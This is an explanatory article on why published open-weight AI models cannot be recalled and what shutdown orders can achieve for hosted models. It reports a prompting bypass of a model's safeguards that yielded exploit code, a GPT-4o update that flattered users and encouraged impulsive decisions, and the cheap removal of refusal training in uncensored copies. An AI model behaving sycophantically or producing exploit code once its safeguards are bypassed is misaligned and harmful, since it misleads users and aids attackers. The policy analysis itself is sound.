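# Why open-weight AI models cannot be recalled, and what shutdown laws can still require

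## Model weights and how a hosted model is switched off

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published the numbers that make it work, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. Examples are DeepSeek's R1, Meta's Llama 4 and the GLM models of the Chinese company Z.ai. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude are hosted models, which people use over the internet while the numbers stay on computers that the developer or a partner company runs.

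The difference matters for stop mandates, which are legal duties on a developer to be able to halt a model, or to halt it when a government orders it. A company that keeps its model private can obey such an order in an evening, as one did in June 2026, but a company that has published its model can't halt the copies other people hold. Defenders and critics of open release mostly agree on this but disagree about what lawmakers should do.

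### Weights, inference and fine-tuning

A modern AI model is a network of small connected processing units, and its weights are the numbers that give the strength of each connection. Software sets these weights during training; programmers don't write them. It runs the network on a vast stock of examples and, each time the output is off, adjusts the weights so that the next attempt is slightly better. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage of training that takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and puts the cost of developing a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars.

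Training produces a set of files containing the model's weights. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights, according to the company's repository, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*. At two bytes per weight, that is about 1.5 terabytes, which fits on an external hard drive. The model therefore costs almost nothing to copy, even though it was very expensive to train.

Inference means running a trained model to get answers or actions from it. The computer loads the weights into memory, turns the user's request into numbers, passes those through the network and builds a reply piece by piece. Running a model the size of GLM-5.2 requires data-centre chips, which most people would have to rent, but far fewer than training it did. Inference doesn't require the training data or any help from the developer.

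Fine-tuning is further training that starts from existing weights and changes them. For instance, a developer can train a general model on a large collection of radiological images to make it better at reading scans. Fine-tuning is usually much cheaper than the original training. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples. Fine-tuning produces a new set of weights that runs independently of the old one.

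Developers share models to different degrees. Some keep a model entirely in-house. Others let people use it through an app or an API (a channel by which a customer's own software sends requests to the model), and a few let customers fine-tune it through the API while the weights stay with the developer. Other developers make the weights available to download. The developer of a fully open-source model also publishes the training data and code and places no restrictions on use. Journalists and companies often say "open source" when they mean only that the weights are public. The missing data and code are a serious loss for researchers studying how a model was made, but they hardly matter for shutting it down, because the weights are enough to run it.

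### What a host can do

When someone types a question into a hosted model, the text travels to a data centre, where software checks that the account is valid and within its usage limit. A smaller AI system, called a classifier, may check the request for signs of misuse before the main model processes it. The chips that hold the weights then compute an answer, which is sent back to the user while the weights stay in the data centre.

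The host can step in at any point along that route. It can close a customer's account and reject any further requests from it. It can also limit how much customers use the model. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back after the events described below, it let most subscribers use at most half of their weekly usage limit on the model for the first week. The host can retrain the classifier to block something it used to let through. It can replace the current model with an earlier one, for everybody or only for some requests. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), when the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The host can also stop inference altogether, which makes the model unavailable to everyone.

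Hosting also lets a company see how people use its model. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could study attempts to get around the safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A company that never sees the requests can't study such attempts and would have trouble knowing when to use its other powers.

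All of these powers depend on possessing the computers that run the weights. The account check, the usage limit and the classifier are separate programs that run between the user and the model, and anyone who runs the weights on their own hardware decides whether to run those programs too. A person who downloads a model becomes the host of that copy, with the same powers to slow, replace or stop it, and the developer has no way to do so.

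A host's control over a model depends on keeping the weights secure. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but warn that current protection may be too weak against sophisticated attackers. If someone stole a hosted model's weights, the developer could not switch off the stolen copy, just as it cannot switch off downloaded copies of a published model.

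### The withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was released to the general public with heavy safeguards. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards through prompting. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of this.

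At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Bloomberg saw a copy, and News Times carries its report as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter required Anthropic, until further notice, to get an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and threatened civil and criminal penalties. It also covered "deemed exports", which means giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, so it applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

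On its face, the order did not restrict American users. But Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, and the order took effect at once, so the company disabled both models for everyone within hours. Customers who used the models through Amazon's cloud service also lost access. IsDown's outage log, *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), reproduces a notice in which Amazon says Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. All other Claude models kept running.

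The two sides disagreed about whether the order was justified, but that had no bearing on whether the model could be switched off. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed only routine defensive work, and later found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

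The law was less settled than the engineering. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that when a company serves a model through an API, the weights never leave its servers. (Here "its servers" must include those of any cloud partners.) A control on the weights alone would therefore have applied mainly to Anthropic's foreign staff, not to ordinary users. To reach the users, the government had to treat access to the running model as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this novel. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department's export bureau had advised that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's powers.

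The models came back in stages. On June 26 a second letter lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for certain trusted partners, and Anthropic restored it to a set of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, but it could sort them by organisation once it had a list. Meanwhile, it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1.

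Anthropic's statement of June 12 objected to "recalling" a commercial model over a narrow flaw, but "withdrawing" is the more accurate word. A carmaker that recalls a car has to get it back from the driver, whereas Anthropic's customers never had the model, so Anthropic could only stop supplying it. That is enough to end the use of a hosted model. It is not enough for a published model, because people who have downloaded the weights still have their copies.

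### GLM-5.2 and the same order

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.2 on June 13, the day after the Commerce Department's letter. At first, people could use it only through Z.ai's own services. Z.ai published the weights on June 16 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, according to NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2-FP8 Overview*. It also put them on a second site, ModelScope. Z.ai released the weights under the MIT licence, a short and permissive software licence, with no regional restrictions, according to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons*.

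A user can run *GLM-5.2* with two commands listed on its Hugging Face page. The first installs free software, and the second downloads the weights and starts a server. The page's sample request goes to an address beginning with "localhost", the name a computer uses for itself. The user doesn't need a Z.ai account, and once the files are downloaded, the model doesn't need a connection to Z.ai.

Suppose Z.ai had received a letter like Anthropic's a week later, on June 19. A US order might carry little force with a Chinese company, so suppose the letter came from a regulator that Z.ai has to obey. Z.ai could have closed its chat site and API, cutting off everyone who used GLM-5.2 through them. It could also have deleted the files from Hugging Face and ModelScope. That would have deterred casual users, but determined ones could have looked for a copy elsewhere. Another *GLM-5.2* page did appear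 on Hugging Face at some point, under a different account.

Z.ai could only have asked people to stop using the copies already on their own machines. Those users had no Z.ai accounts to close, and their requests never passed through its computers, so it could not slow or screen them. It could publish a safer version, but the owner of each copy would decide whether to install it. As Jeremy Kahn notes in *Anthropic's Fable model is back* (2026), anyone running an open model can easily remove the classifiers around it. Anthropic also had a crude solution to the nationality problem: it could cut off everybody, which was more than the letter required. Z.ai could not have complied that way, because it had no means of cutting off people who ran their own copies.

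The date of the letter is decisive because GLM-5.2 was a hosted model between June 13 and June 16, when Z.ai could have stopped it as completely as Anthropic stopped Fable 5. After that, Z.ai could no longer do so, though the model itself had not changed.

Comparing GLM-5.2 with the models the US government had taken offline provides good evidence about control, but it does not show that GLM-5.2 was as dangerous. GLM-5.2 scored 74.4% on FrontierSWE, a test built from long software projects, one point behind Claude Opus 4.8. On SWE-Marathon, which has even longer tasks, it reached only half of Opus 4.8's score. The published comparisons left out Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn found no sign that GLM-5.2 could chain vulnerabilities into working attacks on its own, the ability that set Mythos apart.

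Commentators still drew policy lessons from it. Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, wrote in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that "an export control only works on something that lives in one place". He was talking about capabilities, which had begun to appear in several companies' models, but his point applies more literally to a file of model weights. In *Model Panic*, the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, emphasises that people can run GLM-5.2 without a lasting connection to any provider, and argues that restrictions on American models push users towards Chinese ones. Someone more worried about misuse could conclude from the same fact that strict rules should apply before the weights are released.

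An order to stop a model works only if the recipient can carry it out. For Fable 5, the recipients were one company and a few cloud partners, all known to the government and within its reach. It is less clear what a duty to stop can mean once the developer no longer holds the only copy.

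## Why published weights cannot be recalled

Publishing a model's weights is irrevocable in the sense that no one can make every copy unavailable afterwards. The developer, a hosting site, a court or a government can remove some copies, but none of them can find out how many exist.

Companies that publish weights accept that they cannot be recalled, too. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases "one-directional", because a company can publish a private model but cannot make a published one private again. Three of the paper's contributors work at Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.2. Under the framework, developers should suspend a release if the model crosses certain danger thresholds. If a developer discovers the danger only after publishing, it cannot reverse the release, so the framework offers "ecosystem-level responses", meaning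 action by hosting sites, other companies and society at large.

### Measures that fall short of a recall

Published weights are irrevocable in the sense that nobody can deliberately eliminate every copy, or confirm that none remain, since outsiders cannot detect a copy on a disconnected disk. Every copy of a forgotten model may still disappear in time, as disks fail and owners delete files. GitHub, a code-sharing site, told the US government that even public material on the internet is obscure by default, in a comment that appears in a 2024 report by NTIA, a technology policy agency in the Commerce Department.

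People sometimes say "recall" when they mean a takedown or a withdrawal, which are weaker. A takedown removes a file from one site. A withdrawal, like that of Fable 5, ends supply through every channel the developer controls. Neither affects copies already stored elsewhere.

Ending a licence changes what holders may lawfully do with their copies but does not delete them. The company can then sue people who keep using the model, if it can identify them. Many developers have given up even that option. OpenAI published its gpt-oss models and Google published Gemma 4 under the Apache 2.0 licence, whose terms make the copyright permission irrevocable.

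The original weights stay in circulation after a developer publishes a safer version, and people who want the old behaviour have a reason to keep using the original.

These weaker measures can still be worth taking. Bengio and colleagues describe removal from the big hosting sites as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Someone who has to hunt for a file and judge whether a stranger's copy is genuine may well give up. If the main danger is casual misuse, a takedown could prevent much of the harm. It does much less against a small, determined group, which can keep its own copy or find someone else's.

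Someone with a permanent copy of a model may still be unable to run it. Most people who keep a copy of GLM-5.2 would have to rent chips to run it, and the company renting them out can refuse. NTIA therefore considers a model's size important to how well legal tools such as takedown requests work. Smaller models are harder to restrict this way. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single data-centre chip, and the smallest Gemma 4 models run on phones. Copies that few people can afford to run in 2026 will also still exist when chips are cheaper, and more people will then be able to run them.

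### How copies spread

A release begins when the developer uploads the weights to a site such as Hugging Face. Either the developer or the site can then delete the files, which undoes the release if nobody has downloaded them yet. A developer that uses several sites has to delete the files from each. Google, for instance, offers the Gemma 4 weights through Hugging Face, Kaggle and Ollama.

A developer can have very little time to withdraw a model before others copy it. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers released a language model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. Microsoft acted about as fast as a company can be expected to, but several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*.

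When someone downloads a model, their computer saves a copy of the files to its own disk. The holder can delete that copy, and so can a cloud company if the holder rents the disk from one. The developer can't, because it has no access to the machine.

As with GLM-5.2, a downloaded copy can also run without contacting its developer. Some commercial software checks with the seller's server each time it starts, so the seller can disable it by refusing to answer. Running a model only requires arithmetic on stored numbers, which gives the same result even if the developer objects or no longer exists, and anyone with a copy can choose software that has no such check. Google's *Gemma 4* advertises this as an advantage, saying the small models run "completely offline" on phones and on the Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a bank card.

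Mirrors increase the number of people who would have to cooperate in a recall. A mirror is a copy offered for download from a different place, and only its uploader and its host can delete it. For example, NVIDIA's *gpt-oss-120b* page offers OpenAI's model in NVIDIA's own catalogue. If OpenAI deleted its Hugging Face page, NVIDIA's copy would stay up until NVIDIA removed it. OpenAI could ask NVIDIA to do that, but it would have trouble insisting, because the Apache licence lets anyone pass the model on.

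Peer-to-peer sharing has no central host. BitTorrent, for example, splits a file into small pieces, and each person who downloads pieces also sends them to others. NTIA describes it as a protocol designed specifically to evade control by one party. A site can remove its link to the file, but the file remains on the computers of the people sharing it, and each of them can delete only their own copy. The French company Mistral AI published its Mixtral 8x7B model through a BitTorrent link in December 2023. Even on the first day, Mistral could not have withdrawn the model unless everyone sharing it agreed.

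Some copies are stored on disks not connected to any network. A researcher may archive a model so that others can repeat an experiment, or a company may keep a backup in a cupboard. Only someone who can physically reach the disk can delete such a copy. Police with a warrant could seize it, but they would first have to know it was there.

### What download figures measure

The leading open-weight models have been downloaded billions of times. In 2026, up to mid-August, Hugging Face recorded about 2.045 billion downloads of models in the Qwen family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, along with about 418 million of Google's models and 227 million of Meta's. Alibaba itself claims more than 3 billion downloads for Qwen, across more than 460 models. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from the Chinese trade body CCPIT, attributes the difference to other sites,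 such as ModelScope, which Hugging Face's figures leave out. CCPIT calls the 3 billion cumulative, but Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, places all of them in the previous six months.

These figures count requests for files, not people or copies. Hugging Face counts only requests for certain marker files, so it doesn't count a model several times when the weights are split across many files. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* explains that the count includes requests that ask about a file without fetching it, and that it doesn't filter out automated systems. A company whose software fetches the same model every night can therefore add hundreds of downloads a year. The figures can also be too low. A company that downloads a model once and copies it to 500 machines may count once, and someone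 who gets it by BitTorrent doesn't count at all.

Researchers with better data get much lower totals. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) used Hugging Face's internal records, with repeat downloads removed, and found 2.2 billion downloads for 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. By the public count, Qwen alone nearly matched that five-year total in less than eight months of 2026. Some of the difference is real growth, but much of it probably comes from the counting method.

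Who has the model matters more for a recall than how many people have it, and the developer knows very little about who they are. A carmaker can write to the registered owners of a faulty car. Hugging Face offers organisations on its most expensive plan a log of individual download requests, but its *Hub documentation* specifies that the log is anonymised, so a developer can't use it to write to the people who have the model.

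Downloads are also very unevenly spread. Hugging Face (2026) reported in its spring survey that the 200 most popular models accounted for 49.6% of all downloads on its site. Most of the other models may have few copies, and a prompt deletion might remove them all. But a government would probably want to recall a model that many people find useful, rather than one hardly anyone has noticed, and the useful models have the most copies.

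### The arithmetic of deletion

A simple calculation shows how demanding a complete recall is. Suppose that 1,000 people hold a model and that a regulator asks all of them to delete it. Each complies with probability 99%, which is far better than most such requests could hope for, and each decides independently of the others. The chance that no copy survives is 0.99 multiplied by itself 1,000 times:

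0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004, or about 0.004%.

If 1,000 holders each have one copy of the weights, and each independently has a 99% chance of complying with a recall, the chance that every copy is deleted is about 1 in 23,000. On average, ten copies survive. For an even chance of removing every copy, each holder would need a 99.93% chance of complying. With a million holders, that figure rises to 99.99993%, and a compliance rate of 99% would leave about 10,000 copies.

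The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Suppose instead that all 1,000 copies are on one cloud company's servers and that the company obeys deletion orders 99% of the time. Each copy still has a 99% chance of deletion, but the copies survive or disappear together, so the chance that none survives is also 99%. Real copies fall between these two cases. Many holders rent from the same few cloud companies or download from the same few sites, and one decision by such a company can remove thousands of copies. This gives regulators a good reason to pay attention to large hosts, but that attention doesn't help with copies that people keep on their own disks.

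Holders also differ in how likely they are to delete the model, which makes a full recall harder. If 990 of 1,000 holders are certain to delete it and 10 never will, the average compliance rate is 99%, but the chance of removing every copy is zero. Even smaller differences around the same average lower the chance of complete deletion, as long as holders decide independently. The variation is unlikely to be random, because someone who wants a model for its dangerous capabilities has more reason than most to keep it.

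The calculation also assumes that the number of copies only falls, but news of a removal can lead people to make more. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, announced that it would ban models designed to imitate real people, many of which had been used to make pornography without those people's consent. It gave uploaders a short period before removal. Users organised on the chat service Discord to save the models, and over 5,000 of them reappeared on another site, as described in 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. People can make new copies from a single surviving one, so a recall that removed 999 of 1,000 copies could be undone within a day.

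### Attempts to take models back

Meta lost control of its first LLaMA model before making the weights public. On February 24, 2023, it offered them to researchers who applied for access and agreed to a non-commercial licence, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. A week later, on March 3, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and other torrents followed. CyberScoop reported that one person submitted a change to Meta's own GitHub page that would have added a torrent link.

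Users also put the model on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta responded with takedown requests, which can be very effective within a single site. In a request dated March 20, Meta alleged that most or all of the copies of one GitHub repository (a project's folder on the site) infringed its rights as much as the original did, so GitHub (2023) applied the request to the entire network of 403 repositories. Meta had no comparable company to contact about the torrents.

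Meta had approved each recipient individually and had a licence to enforce, which put it in a better position than most developers would be, but it still couldn't get the model back. As with deletion, one person is enough to defeat controlled sharing, and the more people have a file, the more likely it is that one of them will pass it on.

The developers of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, trained it with the help of LAION, a huge index of images on the web. In December 2023, a Stanford report found that the index included links to images of child sexual abuse. The report also identified Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. David Thiel, who wrote the report, later called for the withdrawal of the "tainted models". Runway, the New York company that had published the model, removed it from Hugging Face on August 29, 2024. According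 to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Runway described the removal as a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained" and did not mention child abuse.

The model was soon available again on the same site. When the user aki0327 reported on Hugging Face's forum that Runway's page returned an error, another user recommended a different page with the same content. A community account owns that page and last updated it on September 7, 2024, nine days after the removal. The page showed 2.36 million downloads in November 2025, by Hugging Face's count. At least two other users have posted copies. One of them, ZXC172, calls the upload an archive in *Stable Diffusion v1.5* and says the model is several generations out of date, so people evidently preserve a model even when better ones are free.

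The withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5 is only limited evidence that published weights cannot be recalled. Runway never said that it wanted every copy gone, and Hugging Face could have deleted the new pages but left them up. The case therefore shows that a developer achieves little by withdrawing a model when the host doesn't cooperate, but not how much a determined effort by every large host would have achieved. The LLaMA torrents are better evidence on that question, because no host's cooperation could have ended them.

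In autumn 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wrote to Google that Gemma, the company's family of open-weight models, had invented criminal allegations against her and linked to news articles that did not exist. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers try out its models. Android Central's *Google shelves Gemma AI after it spat out a bogus claim* quotes Google's explanation that people who weren't developers had been asking the model factual questions there, which Google had never intended. Developers could still use Gemma through Google's API, and those who had downloaded the weights still had them.

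In a second letter on November 21, Blackburn told Google, "Shut your AI models down completely until you can control them" (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability*, 2025). She pointed out that developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications, and concluded that the model "has not been contained". She also wrote that more than 200 million people had downloaded it, probably mistaking downloads for people.

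She described the technical position correctly, whether or not she was right that Google's products are biased against conservatives. But that position meant Google couldn't fully meet her demand. Google could have shut down Gemini, its flagship hosted model, for everyone, but for Gemma it could only have closed its own services and deleted its official download pages. It chose not to go that far. By April 2026 Google was offering a new version, Gemma 4, in AI Studio, and said developers had downloaded Gemma models over 400 million times.

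### The GPT-4o rollback and the gpt-oss weights

OpenAI has both reversed a faulty update to a hosted model and published weights it can't take back, so the two cases can be compared within one company. On April 24, 2025, it began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's tests before launch didn't detect the problem, although some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

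OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company withdrew the new version. It watched how people used the model over the weekend and decided by Sunday that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a host gives a model before each conversation. This reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours, mainly because the engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults. Users didn't have to install or agree to anything, and even those who preferred the flattering version lost it.

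Just over three months later, in August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b after testing whether people could retrain it for dangerous uses. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI could not reverse this release the way it had reversed the GPT-4o update. When they wrote, gpt-oss-120b was being downloaded from Hugging Face over 3 million times a month.

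If gpt-oss-120b had had the same fault, OpenAI, like Z.ai with GLM-5.2, would have been unable to watch conversations or change the system prompt on other people's machines. If it had published corrected weights, careful companies would probably have switched within weeks. Others would have kept the old weights because they had not heard about the problem or had put off testing a new version, and a few might have kept them because they liked the flattery.

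This permanence also benefits people who rely on a model. A hospital that has tested gpt-oss-120b on its own records can keep using the exact version it tested, even if OpenAI stops supporting the model or goes out of business. Customers of a hosted model don't have that assurance, because the host can change or withdraw the model at short notice.

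## Fine-tuned and other modified copies

Many people who download a model's weights change them, creating a new model called a derivative. An order to stop a published model must therefore specify which files it covers. Even a trivial change produces a file that no longer matches the one a regulator has listed, though the changed model may still do everything the regulator was worried about.

### Kinds of derivative

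Ordinary fine-tuning changes a model's weights, usually only slightly. Another method, which takes less computing power, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on file, often called a LoRA (short for "low-rank adaptation"). The file holds adjustments that the computer applies to the weights when it runs the model. People can share a LoRA without sharing the model it modifies, but the LoRA does nothing without that model.

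Merging creates a new model by combining the weights of two or more existing models, for instance by averaging them. It takes little computing power and no training data.

People compress models to run them on cheaper machines. The usual method, quantisation, stores each weight with less precision. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, has 1.7 billion weights, which take up about 3.4 gigabytes at 16 bits each and under one gigabyte at four bits each. The compressed model usually performs slightly worse. Another method, pruning, deletes parts of the model.

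Distillation is a borderline case because it copies a model's behaviour without copying its weights. A developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher, which can be a hosted model whose weights the developer has never had. The resulting model can be hard to classify. For example, DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B by training a Qwen model on the outputs of its own R1 model. The weights derive from Qwen, but DeepSeek trained the model to reason like R1.

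### How many derivatives there are

Hugging Face hosted 3,265,679 models on November 23, 2026, according to Ritch (2026) in *Spanner*. Nobody knows exactly how many of them are derivatives. Researchers usually count derivatives by a tag that identifies the parent model, as *The ATOM Report* (2026) does. One family tree in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) links 146 derivatives to IBM's Granite 3.1. People also modify derivatives, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* attributes 7% of model downloads to models that they had modified at least twice.

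Many derivatives exist because someone wanted a model that refuses less. Developers generally train chat models to turn down harmful requests, and anyone with the weights can undo that training. Casper and colleagues estimate that this may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, even for models that withstand thousands of steps of further training. Hundreds of such versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss appeared within months of its release, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

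The most recent count is in 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). The company searched Hugging Face for material published between January 2024 and early March 2026 and used an AI model to sort the results. It found 12,360 repositories connected with removing safeguards:

| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Original modified models | 3,471 |
| Compressed versions of those models | 8,164 |
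| Merged models | 547 |
| Training datasets | 178 |

These are counts of repositories, and several repositories can hold the same weights. On average, other people had repackaged each original 2.4 times, so deleting the original would usually leave compressed versions online. But three accounts had uploaded 52% of the compressed versions, and one of those accounts, which had uploaded 936, has since disappeared from the site. A host can remove many copies by closing a few accounts, but this doesn't remove the originals.

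An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 "uncensored" models among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face. The two studies searched in different ways over different periods, so the gap between their totals does not measure growth. In 10a Labs' own data, the number of new originals rose from about 89 per month before November 2025 to about 338 per month afterwards. Of 1,643 applications that used these models, 10a Labs classed 25% as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

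### Four ways to define "the model"

Suppose a regulator decides that Qwen3-1.7B has a dangerous ability and orders everyone to stop supplying and running it. The model is too small to be a likely target, but it is a useful example because Ritch has measured many of its relatives. The regulator could define the model by its exact file, by descent from its weights, by its behaviour or by the dangerous ability. The table shows which models each definition would cover.

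| Model | Identical file | Descent from the same weights | Similar behaviour | Same dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy under a new name | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Compressed copy | Not covered | Covered | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| Copy fine-tuned to refuse less | Not covered | Covered | Depends on the test | Covered |
| Copy that has lost the dangerous ability | Not covered | Covered | Probably covered | Not covered |
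| Merge with another model | Not covered | Covered, if one parent is enough | Depends on the mix | Depends on the mix |
| Separate model trained on its outputs | Not covered | Not covered | Possibly covered | Covered, if it learned the ability |
| Unrelated model with the same ability | Not covered | Not covered | Possibly covered | Covered |

No technical fact makes one of these definitions correct. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), written for the European Commission's research centre, concludes that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one. It compares the problem to the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship remains the same after all its parts have been replaced. A regulator can still ask whether a definition covers the copies it is worried about and excludes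 the others.

### Identical files and the Civitai models

Exact copies of a banned model file are the easiest to detect. A computer can calculate a short code, called a hash, from any file. Copies of a file have the same hash even if they are renamed, and changing a single weight produces a different one. A hosting site can therefore automatically compare every upload with a list of banned hashes, with almost no risk of blocking the wrong file. However, compressing the model or saving it in another format also changes the hash, so the list will miss those copies.

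Hashes can identify exact copies of a model even when they have been renamed, as happened with the image models of real people that Civitai banned in 2025. Civitai was responding to pressure from payment processors and to new legislation, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. It deleted at least 50,000 of these models, and by July users had moved more than 5,000 to Hugging Face. The uploaders used generic names such as "Test model", so searching for a celebrity's name found nothing.

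404 Media still identified the files by their hashes. Two researchers at the University of Zurich had recorded the hash and other details of each deleted model, and the people archiving the models ran a website where anyone could look up a hash and find the new copy. Hugging Face could presumably have used the same hashes to block the uploads. The uploaders could have evaded such a check by altering the files slightly, but they had little reason to if nobody was checking.

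Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* independently found such models on the site a week later. Transformer sent Hugging Face links to the ones it had reviewed, and the company removed only some of them. Transformer also noted that many of the "models" were LoRAs, made for use with separate image generators. An order that covered only complete models would have missed these LoRAs, while an order against the image generators would have affected many users who had never made a picture of a real person.

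### Descent from the same weights

Modifying a model completely changes its file's hash but usually changes the weights only a little, so researchers can often recognise a modified copy by comparing weights. Ritch's method gives a distance of 0 for models with the same weights and about 1.57 for unrelated ones. After 100 steps of fine-tuning, a copy of Qwen3-1.7B was 0.018 from the original. An equal merge of Qwen3-1.7B with its base version (the model before Alibaba trained it to follow instructions) was about 0.14 from each parent. Compressing a model to eight bits moved it 0.02 from the original, and compressing to four bits moved it 0.26.

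Enough further training can nearly erase the resemblance. The median distance from the original was 1.44 for models that had gone through another round of large-scale training. Meta made Llama 3.2 1B by cutting down a larger Llama model and then distilling, and the two were 1.565 apart, almost indistinguishable from a pair of unrelated models. Distilled students looked entirely unrelated to their teachers. Ritch didn't test the method against people trying to hide a model's origin, which anyone evading an order would have reason to do.

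A regulator could rely on the parent tags instead, but nobody verifies them. Ritch checked 101 tags and found two models whose weights appeared unrelated to the listed parent. In several other cases the listed parent was a relative, but another model was a closer match. For example, eight models tagged as descendants of Qwen3-1.7B were much closer to the base version of that model. That would matter for the imaginary order, because the base version is an ancestor of Qwen3-1.7B and might not have the dangerous ability. Ritch's distance doesn't show which of two models came first.

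A definition based on descent also covers too much. A company might fine-tune Qwen3-1.7B to sort customer complaints and destroy the dangerous ability in the process, yet its model would still descend from the banned weights. If the definition sets no minimum contribution, it would also cover a merged model in which Qwen3-1.7B contributed 1% of each weight.

### Similar behaviour and dangerous abilities

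A regulator concerned with what a model does could compare models' behaviour directly. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two ways to do this. One compares ability profiles, meaning how well each model performs in several broad areas. The other compares the models' answers question by question. The two methods can give different results. For example, two models may both get 80% of a test right but make different mistakes, so their profiles are similar but their answers differ. The researchers favour profiles for general-purpose models and leave policymakers to decide how similar two models must be.

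The choice of test matters most for copies that refuse fewer requests. Such a copy answers ordinary exam questions almost exactly as the original does, but it also answers harmful requests that the original refuses. If the regulator measured similarity by refusals, the most worrying copy would count as a different model and the order would not cover it. Comparing ability profiles avoids that mistake, but it also treats the safeguarded and unsafeguarded versions as equivalent. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's tendencies, and therefore its risk, can change while its abilities stay the same.

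Behaviour can reveal a relationship between models that their weights no longer show. Ritch also used PhyloLM, which compares models' outputs, and found that models still behaved much like their originals after long further training. But separately trained models from the same company also behaved more alike than models from different companies, so an order based on behaviour could wrongly cover other Qwen models. The method also did not reliably detect distillation. Student models were no closer to their teachers after distillation than before it, although seven examples are too few to be conclusive.

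Defining the model by its dangerous ability best fits the reason for the order. This definition would cover distilled students that had learned the ability and exclude the complaint sorter. But it would also cover unrelated models from other companies, so the order would in effect become a rule about a whole class of models. It is also the hardest definition to apply. A site can check a hash in seconds, but finding out what a model can do requires testing, and a poor test may miss an ability that a little fine-tuning would bring out. People running a model might not know that the order applied to them.

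A workable order would probably need more than one definition of what it covers. It could require hosts to block listed files immediately and treat descent from those files as a reason to test a model rather than as proof that it is dangerous.

### When a modifier becomes responsible

Lawmakers have mostly focused on when a person who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties. Their answers depend on how much computing power the person used.

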